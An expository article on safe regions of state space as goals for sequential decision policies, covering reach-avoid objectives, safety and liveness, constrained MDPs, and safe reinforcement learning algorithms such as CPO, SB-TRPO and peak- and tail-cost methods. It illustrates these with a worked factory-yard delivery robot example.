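# Safe regions of state space as goals for sequential decision policies

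## What a region goal is: remaining in, entering, leaving and avoiding sets of states

A region goal requires a system to remain inside, enter, leave or avoid some set of states. Such goals suit machines that act repeatedly in surroundings their designers can only partly predict, such as a drone that must not hit a wall or a car that must reach an address without leaving the road. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give self-driving cars and small delivery robots as existing examples of such machines, and observe that nobody can specify in advance every situation they will meet. A designer cannot write down the right action for each case, but can often say which states are acceptable.

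Control theory and computer science came to the idea separately. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces it in control theory to the 1940s, when Nagumo gave conditions under which a moving system that starts inside a set never leaves it. In computer science, the paper traces it to 1977, when Leslie Lamport introduced safety as a property of programs, meaning that "bad" things do not happen. Its counterpart, liveness, means that "good" things eventually happen. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a machine improves its behaviour by trial and error, now work with the same goals. They disagree mostly about how to turn such a goal into a number or a test for judging the machine's behaviour.

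### A robot, its policy and its runs

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a factory yard from a depot to a loading dock, and should keep out of a lane that forklifts use. The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. A state of the yard might record the robot's position and speed. The actions might be to drive in one of four directions or to wait, and the probabilities account for events such as a wheel slipping on wet ground.

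"Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. A region is a set of states, so a region goal can depend only on information in the state. For example, "Keep out of the lane while a forklift is coming" works as a region goal only if the state includes the forklift's position.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, based on the current state or the history so far. In *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) call a policy stationary if it depends only on the current state, and pure if it involves no randomness. They recall the classical result that, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions and no time limit, some pure stationary policy maximizes the probability of reaching a given target state.

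The policy and the MDP together produce a run, also called a trajectory: $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2$ and so on. For a stationary policy $\pi$ and a run of $T$ steps, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the probability of the run as a product. Without the terms for reward it is

$$p(\text{run}) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. If the robot starts at the depot, the policy drives forward for certain at each of two steps, and the wheels grip with probability 0.9 each time, then the run in which both moves succeed has probability 0.81. The number $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the goal applies. It may be finite or unlimited.

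### Regions and margins

The simplest way to specify a region is with a yes/no test, such as whether the robot is in the lane. A margin function carries more information by assigning each state a number, positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. For the yard, the margin could be the distance in metres from the edge of the lane, made negative when the robot is in the lane. A robot two metres outside the lane then has margin 2, and one half a metre inside it has margin −0.5. Ames and colleagues use this convention and count the boundary, where the margin is zero, as part of the safe set. Other papers reverse the sign. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) uses positive values to mark failure and negative values to mark the target.

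Many margin functions describe the same region. Doubling every value does not change which states are in the region, but it does change any criterion that uses the size of the margin. A positive margin also does not guarantee that the robot can stay safe. A robot two metres from the lane and moving fast may be unable to stop in time. Control theorists therefore also compute the largest safe set, which contains all the states from which some policy can keep the system away from unsafe states forever.

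### The four goals

$S$ is a safe region, $G$ is a target, $D$ is a dangerous region that the system may start in, and $U$ is an unsafe region. The third column of the table below assumes a finite horizon and uses a margin function $m$ for each row's set, which is positive inside that set.

| Goal | Condition on the run | With a margin function | KAOS pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain in $S$ | $s_t \in S$ at every step $t \le T$ | $\min_t m(s_t) \ge 0$ | Maintain |
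| Enter $G$ | $s_t \in G$ at some step $t \le T$ | $\max_t m(s_t) \ge 0$ | Achieve |
| Leave $D$ | $s_t \notin D$ at some step $t \le T$ | $\min_t m(s_t) < 0$ | Cease |
| Avoid $U$ | $s_t \notin U$ at every step $t \le T$ | $\max_t m(s_t) < 0$ | Avoid |

Remaining in $S$ is the same as avoiding every state outside $S$, and leaving $D$ is the same as entering the set of states outside $D$. So there are two kinds of goal. Remaining and avoiding are "always" goals, which must hold at every step, while entering and leaving are "eventually" goals, which need to hold at only one step. A run that fails to avoid $U$ has entered $U$, so for any policy, the probability of avoiding $U$ is one minus the probability of entering it.

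The last column of the table comes from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a planned system has to do. KAOS, one of its methods, has long sorted goals by the same four patterns. Matulevičius and Heymans (2005), in *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model*, define them by whether a property must always hold (Maintain), never hold (Avoid), eventually hold (Achieve) or eventually stop holding (Cease). Van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), credits the classification to work from 1993 and explains that Achieve and Cease goals generate behaviour, because they require something to happen, while Maintain and Avoid goals restrict it. KAOS also has Optimise goals, which are used to compare behaviours and favour the better ones.

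Van Lamsweerde qualifies the "always" goals by requiring the property to hold permanently unless some other property holds. The robot might have to stay out of the lane unless the yard manager has closed it to forklifts. A designer can build this exception into the region by letting $U$ contain only the states in which the robot is in the lane and the lane is open to forklifts.

A "leave" goal only requires the system to be outside the region at one step. A robot that rolls out of a smoke-filled room and then back in has met the goal. Someone who wants the robot to stay out needs a combination of goals.

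### Reach-avoid and reach-and-stay

Most practical tasks pair an "always" goal with an "eventually" goal because, as Hsu and colleagues explain, a robot can usually stay safe by standing still forever, and can more easily reach its destination if it may break the safety rules on the way. The reach-avoid goal rules out both behaviors by requiring the system to enter the target without first entering the unsafe region. Formally, there must be a step $t \le T$ with $s_t \in G$ and with $s_k \notin U$ for every $k \le t$.

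With one margin function $m_G$ for the target and another, $m_S$, for the safe region, a single number captures this. Turning the signs of Hsu and colleagues around to match the convention above, the score of a run is

$$\max_{t}\ \min\Big\{\, m_G(s_t),\ \min_{k \le t} m_S(s_k) \Big\}.$$

Suppose the robot's safety margins over four states are 3, 1, 2 and 2 metres, and its target margins are −6, −3, −1 and 0.5. At the last state the robot is in the target, its smallest safety margin so far is 1, and the score is 0.5. If the robot had briefly entered the lane at the second state, with a safety margin of −0.2, the score would drop to −0.2. Later progress could not raise it any higher, because the inner minimum includes the violation at every later step. If the score were a sum, good steps could make up for the bad one.

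A reach-avoid goal cannot be solved by treating reaching and avoiding separately. Hsu and colleagues point out that the states from which such a goal is achievable generally differ from those from which the system can reach the target and can also stay safe for ever. A robot on a traffic island surrounded by forklift lanes can stay safe by waiting and can reach the dock by crossing a lane, but it cannot reach the dock without entering a lane. Conversely, a robot with failed brakes on a slope may be bound to end up in the lane but roll through the dock first. It still meets the reach-avoid goal, which places no condition on what happens after arrival. This makes reach-avoid goals useful for expressing preconditions, as in Hsu and colleagues' example of a car that must not enter an intersection before reaching a spot where conflicting traffic can see it.

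Reach-avoid goals remain an active research subject. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cost and looks for low-cost policies among those that satisfy a constraint on the probability of success.

The other common combination is reach-and-stay, in which the system must enter $G$ and, from some step onwards, never leave it. Over an unlimited horizon, control engineers want this from a machine that has to settle down, such as a drone hovering at a point. But if the run ends at step $T$, the system meets this definition whenever it is in $G$ at step $T$, even if it has only just entered. A designer who wants a longer stay has to add a minimum length. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually", can express all these combinations and longer ones.

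### What a finite run can settle

"Always" and "eventually" goals differ in what an observer can conclude before a run ends. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines this difference precisely for programs that run forever. Any run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. For example, once the robot has been in the lane, the goal of never being there has failed. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any partial run, so a robot that has not reached the dock after a million steps might reach it on the next.

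*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) uses the term co-safety for goals where every successful run has a finite beginning that proves the goal has been met. "The system eventually reaches $s$" is an example, because a single arrival proves it. No finite number of safe steps can prove that the system will stay safe for ever. For some goals, a finite run can neither prove success nor rule it out. The same work gives the example "$s$ occurs infinitely often". Reach-and-stay over an unlimited horizon is another, since a robot at the dock may still drive off, and one that has driven off may still return for good.

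A reach-avoid goal requires one condition to hold until another comes true. Alpern and Schneider analyse properties of this form as the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and they prove that every property of infinite runs can be split this way. The split matters for proofs as well as for observation. A safety proof shows that some condition, once true, stays true at every step. A liveness proof typically needs a quantity that decreases as the system makes progress and cannot decrease for ever.

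All this assumes that the observer cannot rule out any continuation. Knowledge of the system changes the verdicts, and Bollig (2026) gives a small example in *Runtime Verification*. A system repeats a neutral signal for a while, then gives either an "error" or a different signal, and after that gives only the neutral signal forever. A monitor checks the goal that no error ever occurs. Its output is "undecided" during the first stretch, then becomes "false" if the error comes or "true" if the other signal comes. It can be "true" even though the run has no end, because after the other signal the system can no longer produce an error. In the yard, an observer who knows that the robot shuts down at the dock can confirm as soon as it arrives there that it will never enter the lane.

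A finite horizon also removes the asymmetry, but only at the last step. If the horizon is 200 steps, a run of 200 safe steps confirms the goal of remaining in the region, and a run of 200 steps without an arrival refutes the goal of arriving. Until then, a safe run doesn't yet confirm the goal of remaining, and a run without an arrival doesn't yet refute the goal of arriving.

### Three choices in judging a policy

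A region goal sorts runs into good and bad. It does not by itself rank policies, because each policy produces many runs. Ranking them also requires choosing how to score a single run, how to combine scores across runs, and how long a run to consider. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of stating a safety constraint, and much of the variation among them comes from these choices.

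A run can be scored as a yes or no, by the number of unsafe steps, or by the smallest safety margin during the run. A robot that stays in an unsafe lane for 100 steps and one that enters it for one step both fail the yes/no test, but their counts are 100 and 1.

The scores can then be summarized as an average, a probability or a worst case. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, treat the average and the probability as cases of one constraint. A function scores the whole run over the horizon, and the constraint applies to the expected score. If the function adds up costs, the constraint limits expected total cost. If it is 1 for a run that stays in the safe set throughout and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of staying safe. The two constraints are not equivalent,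 but with a suitable choice of cost, the limit on expected cost can imply the constraint on probability. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a policy can meet a limit on expected cost by balancing rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs.

A worst-case criterion allows no such balancing. The stronger version requires success in every run that the model permits, while the weaker version requires success almost surely, meaning with probability one. Suppose the robot's wheels slip with probability one half at each attempt to move. With unlimited time, the robot gets moving almost surely, but this satisfies only the weaker version, because the model also permits a run, with probability zero, in which the wheels slip forever.

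The horizon can change the ranking of two policies even when the score and the way of combining runs stay the same. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues compare a steady policy, which has a 1/2 chance of reaching the target at every step, with a cyclic policy, whose chances repeat in the order 0, 7/8, 0. After one step the steady policy leads by 1/2 to 0. After two steps the cyclic policy leads by 7/8 to 3/4. After three they are level at 7/8, and the pattern repeats forever. Neither policy is therefore better at all long horizons, though both eventually reach the target almost surely. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each later step counts less, limits the horizon more gradually and also affects the ranking.

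### Four routes across the yard

Four policies for the delivery robot illustrate these differences. The target is the loading dock, the unsafe region is the forklift lane, and the horizon is 200 steps. Once the robot reaches the dock, it stays there.

- **Shortcut** goes through a narrow gap beside the lane. In 1% of runs the robot tips off the kerb and lies in the lane for 100 steps, until a worker carries it away, and it never arrives. In all other runs it arrives without touching the lane.
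- **Edge** follows the painted border of the lane. The robot always arrives, but in half of its runs it crosses the line for one step on the way.
- **Long** goes round the outside of the yard, where the robot often has to wait at gates. It never enters the lane. It arrives within 200 steps in 90% of runs, and eventually in all of them.
- **Parked** leaves the robot at the depot. It never moves and never enters the lane.

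| Route | Probability of arriving | Probability of entering the unsafe region | Expected unsafe steps | Reach-avoid probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Edge | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Long | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected number of unsafe steps is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 for Shortcut and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for Edge. Shortcut spends twice as many steps in the lane as Edge on average, but is one fiftieth as likely to enter it.

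In every row, the number in the second column of numbers is at most the number in the third. Wachi and colleagues state the general inequality that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. It holds because every run that enters the unsafe region adds at least one step to the count. The two figures are equal for Edge, where each unsafe run adds exactly one step, and differ by a factor of 100 for Shortcut.

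The reach-avoid column can't always be calculated from the arrival and entry columns. Shortcut's reach-avoid probability is 0.99 because the runs that enter the lane are the same runs that fail to arrive. If the robot had reached the dock in every run that entered the lane, and had failed to arrive in a different 1% of runs for a harmless reason, the arrival and entry probabilities would be unchanged but the reach-avoid probability would be 0.98.

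With an unlimited horizon, only Long's figures change. Its probability of arriving rises from 0.90 to 1, and so does its reach-avoid probability.

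## Scoring unsafe time with penalties and cost budgets

A common way to turn a region goal into a criterion is to assign a positive score to every step the policy spends in the unsafe region. The designer can subtract this score from the reward as a penalty, or total it separately and set a limit on the total, called a budget. Both methods add up a quantity over each run and average the totals over runs.

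### One number for each policy

In the yard, let the reward $r$ be 1 on the step when the robot reaches the dock and 0 otherwise. Let the cost $c$ be 1 for each step in the forklift lane and 0 elsewhere. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unsafe step, a policy $\pi$ scores

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] = J(\pi) - \lambda\, C(\pi),$$

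where $J(\pi)$ is the probability of arriving and $C(\pi)$ is the expected number of unsafe steps.

The main attraction of a sum is that it splits at any step into what the robot collects now and what it can expect afterwards. The best achievable value $V_t(s)$ from state $s$ at step $t$ therefore satisfies a Bellman equation,

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big\},$$

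which a computer can solve backwards from the last step. The penalty changes the reward but not the form of the equation, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms still work. The same convenience has drawn researchers to budgets on total cost. Wachi and colleagues list 23 algorithms for limits on expected total cost, but only four for limits on the probability of ever being unsafe.

A sum is also the right measure when every unsafe step does the same expected harm. Suppose a forklift hits a robot in the lane with probability 0.001 per step. Over 100,000 deliveries, Shortcut leads to about 95 collisions and Edge to 50, even though Edge enters the lane fifty times as often. If the concern is collisions, the expected number of unsafe steps correctly ranks Edge as safer.

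The scores of the three routes that ever arrive depend on the penalty as follows. Parked always scores 0.

| Penalty per unsafe step | Shortcut | Edge | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Edge scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 0.2, and Long scores highest when it is above 0.2. Shortcut never scores highest at any penalty, because Edge does better on both arrivals and unsafe steps.

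Most learning algorithms also multiply the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an unsafe step at $t = 200$ counts 13% as much as one at the start. The yard figures here use no discounting, which is possible because the horizon is finite.

### A budget and the price of an unsafe step

The right penalty is hard to choose, because it has to put arrivals and unsafe steps on one scale. A constrained MDP replaces it with a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

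$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d.$$

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. They argue that it cleanly separates the task from safety, whereas a weighted sum needs tuning and does not guarantee that the policy will stay within any limit. A yard manager can set the budget in ordinary units, such as one unsafe step per ten deliveries, and check it against the robot's logs. The check takes longer when incidents are rare but long. With Shortcut, for example, there is a 37% chance that 100 deliveries include no unsafe steps.

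With a budget of 0.6 expected unsafe steps, Edge is the best policy. It always arrives and averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, but it enters the lane in half of its runs. Edge alone exceeds a budget of 0.1, so the best policy then takes Edge in 20% of runs and Long in 80%. This policy arrives with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 and enters the lane in 10% of runs.

The Lagrangian connects the budget to the penalty. It charges $\lambda$ for each expected unsafe step above the budget and gives a credit of $\lambda$ for each one below:

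$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximizing $L$ over policies is the ordinary penalty problem, since $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy. For any policy within the budget, $L$ is at least the policy's reward, so the maximum of $L$, written $g(\lambda)$, is at least the best reward within the budget. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this upper bound. In a finite constrained MDP, under mild conditions, the smallest bound equals the best reward within the budget, a result called strong duality.

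For the yard with $d = 0.1$, Edge gives $g(\lambda) = 1 - 0.4\lambda$ up to $\lambda = 0.2$, and Long gives $g(\lambda) = 0.9 + 0.1\lambda$ from there on. The minimum is 0.92, at $\lambda = 0.2$, which matches the reward of the 20/80 mixture. This multiplier is the gain in arrival probability per extra unsafe step allowed. If the manager raises the budget from 0.1 to 0.2, the robot can take Edge in 40% of runs and arrive with probability 0.94. That is a gain of 0.02 for 0.1 more unsafe steps, or 0.2 per step. With a budget of 0.6, Edge leaves some of the budget unused, so the multiplier is zero.

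At $\lambda = 0.2$, Edge, Long and every mixture of the two have the same penalized score, so the correct penalty alone does not identify the correct policy. Only the budget determines how often to use each.

When the model is unknown, a learner can search for the price while it improves the policy. It raises $\lambda$ when its estimated cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, using

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(C(\pi) - d)\}$$

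with a small step size $\beta$. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that the learner can violate the budget until this process converges. If $\lambda$ starts too low, the early policies are unsafe, and if it starts too high, learning is slow.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

For a known finite model, a constrained MDP can be written as a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its variables are state-action frequencies,

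$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Both totals are linear in these variables, so the problem becomes

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.$$

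The last line is a conservation law. The robot can only act in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. A solution directly gives a policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)$ divided by the total for that state.

Without the budget, the possible frequencies form a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective always has a maximum at some corner, so one of those policies is optimal. The budget cuts the solid along a plane, which creates new corners partway along the old edges. Each new corner corresponds to a mixture of two of the original policies. The 20/80 mixture arises this way from a single budget, and the robot needs only one coin toss, at the depot, to carry it out.

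Randomizing is optimal for the stated problem, but the resulting mixture may not be what the manager wanted. Over 1,000 deliveries, a mixture of 20% Edge and 80% Long enters the lane about 100 times, for one step each. A mixture of 10% Shortcut and 90% Long has the same expected 100 unsafe steps, but they come from about one incident. The first mixture ranks higher under the criterion because its arrival probability is 0.92 instead of 0.909, which gives about 11 more arrivals.

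### Charging once, at first entry

Supporters of sums can reply that the fault lies in the cost function. If it only matters whether the robot ever enters the lane, the designer should penalize only the first entry. When that entry has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is the probability of ever entering. With a penalty of $\mu$ per unit of cost, Shortcut scores $0.99 - 0.01\mu$, Edge scores $1 - 0.5\mu$ and Long scores 0.90. Shortcut now beats Edge when $\mu$ is above about 0.02 and beats Long when $\mu$ is below 9. Shortcut also wins under a budget of 0.01 on this cost.

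The new cost requires adding a yes/no entry to the state that records whether the robot has been in the lane before, because the robot may have the same position and speed on its second visit as on its first. With this entry, the cost again depends only on the current state and action, so the Bellman equation and the linear program still apply.

The same trick can turn a limit on the average into a limit on every run. Wachi and colleagues add the remaining budget $\eta$ to the state, where it starts at the limit $d$ and follows $\eta_{t+1} = (\eta_t - c_t)/\gamma$. Keeping the total within the limit is then equivalent to keeping $c_t \le \eta_t$ at every step $t$. In the yard, an undiscounted limit of one unsafe step per run allows Edge and rules out Shortcut.

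### What a reward can express

The "reward hypothesis" in reinforcement learning holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this for Markov rewards, which depend on the latest state, action and next state but not on earlier history. They described a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each type, they proved that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks in certain environments.

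Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. For the yard robot, this is like a rule that it must use the north gate on one leg of a round trip and the south gate on the other. If "north then south" and "south then north" are both optimal, then both gates are optimal on each leg, so "north then north" is optimal too, although the rule forbids it. This problem goes away if the state on the return leg records which gate the robot used on the way out.

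Abel and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time algorithm, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They applied it to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward, so failures also occur outside specially built examples. However, random sets of policies are a poor model of region goals, which have a much simpler structure.

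*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. One of them, the reward machine, adds a finite memory that updates at each step and determines which reward function applies. The flag for first entry is a reward machine with two memory states. Reward machines can express all the objectives that Markov rewards can, plus others.

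Subramani and colleagues proved that some goals in temporal logic have no equivalent discounted reward, even when a reward machine adds memory. This is because expected discounted reward is continuous, so a small change in a policy can only change it slightly. Suppose the goal is never to enter the lane over an unlimited horizon, and a robot steps into the lane with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. For every positive $\varepsilon$, the robot eventually enters with probability one, while at $\varepsilon = 0$ it never does. The probability of success therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when $\varepsilon$ reaches 0, and no expected discounted reward can change that abruptly. With a finite horizon, the probability changes smoothly and the difficulty disappears.

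They also show that no expected score of runs can express a threshold goal, such as wanting a certain kind of run to occur with probability at least one half and being indifferent to any higher probability. If a score rewards such runs at all, making them more likely always raises the expected score. A budget can express a threshold, so the constrained form can capture some goals that no single reward can. For example, if the cost is 1 at first entry to the lane, the limit $d = 0.05$ allows all policies that enter it in at most 5% of runs and ranks them by reward alone.

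These theorems are a mild restriction for the four basic region goals over a finite horizon. A designer can always add enough memory to the state to record whether the run has succeeded, and give a reward of 1 at the end if it has. The expected reward is then the probability of meeting the goal. The problem in the yard example is more ordinary. The easy choice of one unit of cost per unsafe step measures how long the run spends in the unsafe region rather than whether it enters.

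### Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

The linear program is impractical when the state has dozens of continuous variables. In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which trains a neural-network policy under a cost budget. Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee that the policy nearly complies with the budget at every update, not just at the end of training.

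CPO improves the policy in small steps. It uses data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's average choice in that state. It then picks the policy with the greatest estimated reward among those that keep estimated cost within $d$ and lie in a "trust region" around $\pi_k$. The trust region contains the policies whose action probabilities differ from those of $\pi_k$ by at most $\delta$, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO ignores reward for that update and reduces cost as fast as it can.

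The estimates contain an error because they use the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. The theorem bounds the resulting violation:

$$C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the steps are very small, and it also assumes that the learner knows the advantages exactly.

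In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for actions such as reaching a goal or pushing a box, and incurs cost for touching hazards. Its developers found that their baseline algorithms needed to be stronger or better tuned. Other researchers later maintained and extended it as Safety Gymnasium, adding tasks with speed limits. The customary cost limit is an average total of 25 per episode, so an algorithm can meet the benchmark's standard while its robot regularly touches hazards.

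### Training for zero cost

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive limits of this kind. They accept a budget for resources such as battery charge, but argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so the limit should be zero. At zero, it no longer matters whether the cost counts unsafe steps or entries into the unsafe region. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means the policy enters the region with probability zero. In the yard, only Long and Parked meet this limit.

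Existing algorithms handle a cost limit of zero poorly. A learned penalty can only rise, because the measured cost is never below the limit. For much of its training, CPO reduces cost without regard to reward. Wagner and colleagues illustrate the harm with a small example in which the rewarding route passes through a state where one action is dangerous and another is safe. CPO reduces cost fastest by avoiding that state, so it never learns to go there and take the safe action.

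SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction available inside the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. With $\beta = 1$, it behaves as CPO does. For finite MDPs, Wagner and colleagues proved that exact updates with $\beta < 1$ converge to the lowest achievable cost and to the highest reward among policies with that cost. The version for neural networks approximates these updates and has weaker guarantees.

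They compared SB-TRPO, with $\beta = 0.75$, against ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. All ten had a cost limit of zero, and each algorithm trained for 20 million steps from five random starting points. Besides average reward and cost, the comparison recorded the share of episodes without any violation. On Point Goal, where a simple robot has to reach a target among many hazards, some of the results were:

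| Algorithm | Average reward | Average total cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

The two Lagrangian methods adjust a penalty during training, and CUP projects each update back towards the budget. SB-TRPO struck a useful balance between safety and reward, since CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian were safer but received almost no reward or negative reward. It still fell far short of its target of zero violations. Its average cost of 18 would meet the customary limit of 25, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation. Its share of safe episodes ranged from 66% to 79% on the four navigation tasks that involve pushing a box or reaching a goal, and was at least 98% on the other three tasks.

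The results also include a real case like that of Edge and Shortcut. On Swimmer Velocity, where a simulated swimmer has to respect a speed limit, CUP had an average cost of 0.14 and SB-TRPO had 0.87. But SB-TRPO was safe in 98% of episodes and CUP in 90%. SB-TRPO's violations were rarer but much larger, and its average cost varied widely.

Wagner and colleagues also gave the other algorithms a cost limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the algorithms became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe. This supports the complaint that a positive limit can allow more violations while adding little reward. All these figures describe policies after training in simulation, where violations are harmless, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding run-time safeguards before deployment.

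### Limiting the peak

A sum can also hide one severe violation among many harmless steps. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the largest cost in a run instead of the total. If the cost is 1 in the lane and 0 elsewhere, the expected peak is the probability of entering the lane. If the cost measures depth inside the lane, the peak is the greatest depth reached.

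Their main theoretical result is that strong duality can fail for a peak limit, which undermines methods that search for a Lagrange multiplier. In their example, one action ends the run with reward 4 and cost 0. The other continues the run with reward 8 and cost 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. A memoryless policy ends the run with probability $p$ at each step. Its expected peak cost is $(1-p)/2$, so a limit of 0.4 requires $p \ge 0.2$. The best expected discounted reward is then about 25.7, while the smallest Lagrangian upper bound is 64.8.

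The gap arises because the policy has no memory. The first costly step sets the peak at 0.5, and further costly steps cannot raise it. A policy that continues with probability 0.8 at the first step, and if so continues forever, has an expected peak of 0.4 and an expected reward of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8. In an ordinary constrained MDP, some memoryless policy always does as well as a policy with memory. With a peak limit, this holds only if the state records the highest cost so far.

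Mukhopadhyay and colleagues keep the original state but replace the Lagrangian. They minimize whichever is larger, the negative reward divided by a constant $\beta$ or the amount by which the peak exceeds its limit. Training therefore reduces the violation when it is the larger of the two and improves reward otherwise. They prove that, for rewards on a unit scale, the violation at the optimum is at most $\epsilon$ if $\beta$ is at least $1/((1-\gamma)\epsilon)$. They also train against the worst case within a set of possible models, because a real system may differ from its simulator.

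The tests used two simulated systems with randomly altered gravity. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the cart had to stay within one unit of the centre. The robust version kept its peak cost at zero under larger changes in gravity than in training, while a standard method with a learned penalty exceeded the limit. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with a limit on joint torque, all the methods were safe during training. Under altered gravity, the robust version kept the peak cost below its limit of 0.1 and earned the highest reward. Two systems are a narrow test, and the formula that estimates the peak is equivalent to the original constraint only for deterministic systems.

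### Limiting the tail

A constraint on how often the total cost may be large falls between a constraint on the average and one on the peak. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) requires the probability that the total cost $K$ of a run exceeds a limit $\ell$ to be at most $\varepsilon$. A learner could count the runs that exceed the limit, but if only one run in a thousand does, a batch of a thousand runs contains about one example to learn from.

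Their algorithm, Canary, uses the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost instead. Cantelli's inequality states that, whatever the distribution,

$$\Pr(K \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - m)^2} \quad \text{for } \ell > m.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when $(1/\varepsilon - 1)\,\sigma^2 \le (\ell - m)^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. Canary adds the cost accumulated so far to the state so that it can estimate the variance with a Bellman equation. The updates otherwise follow CPO.

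The inequality gives a valid upper bound, but the bound can be far above the true probability. Suppose the yard manager allows more than 10 unsafe steps in at most 2% of runs. Shortcut meets this rule because it exceeds 10 steps in only 1% of runs. But its total cost has mean 1 and standard deviation about 10, so the inequality guarantees only that the probability of exceeding 10 steps is at most 55%, and Canary's constraint would reject it. The constraint would accept Edge, whose total cost has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5.

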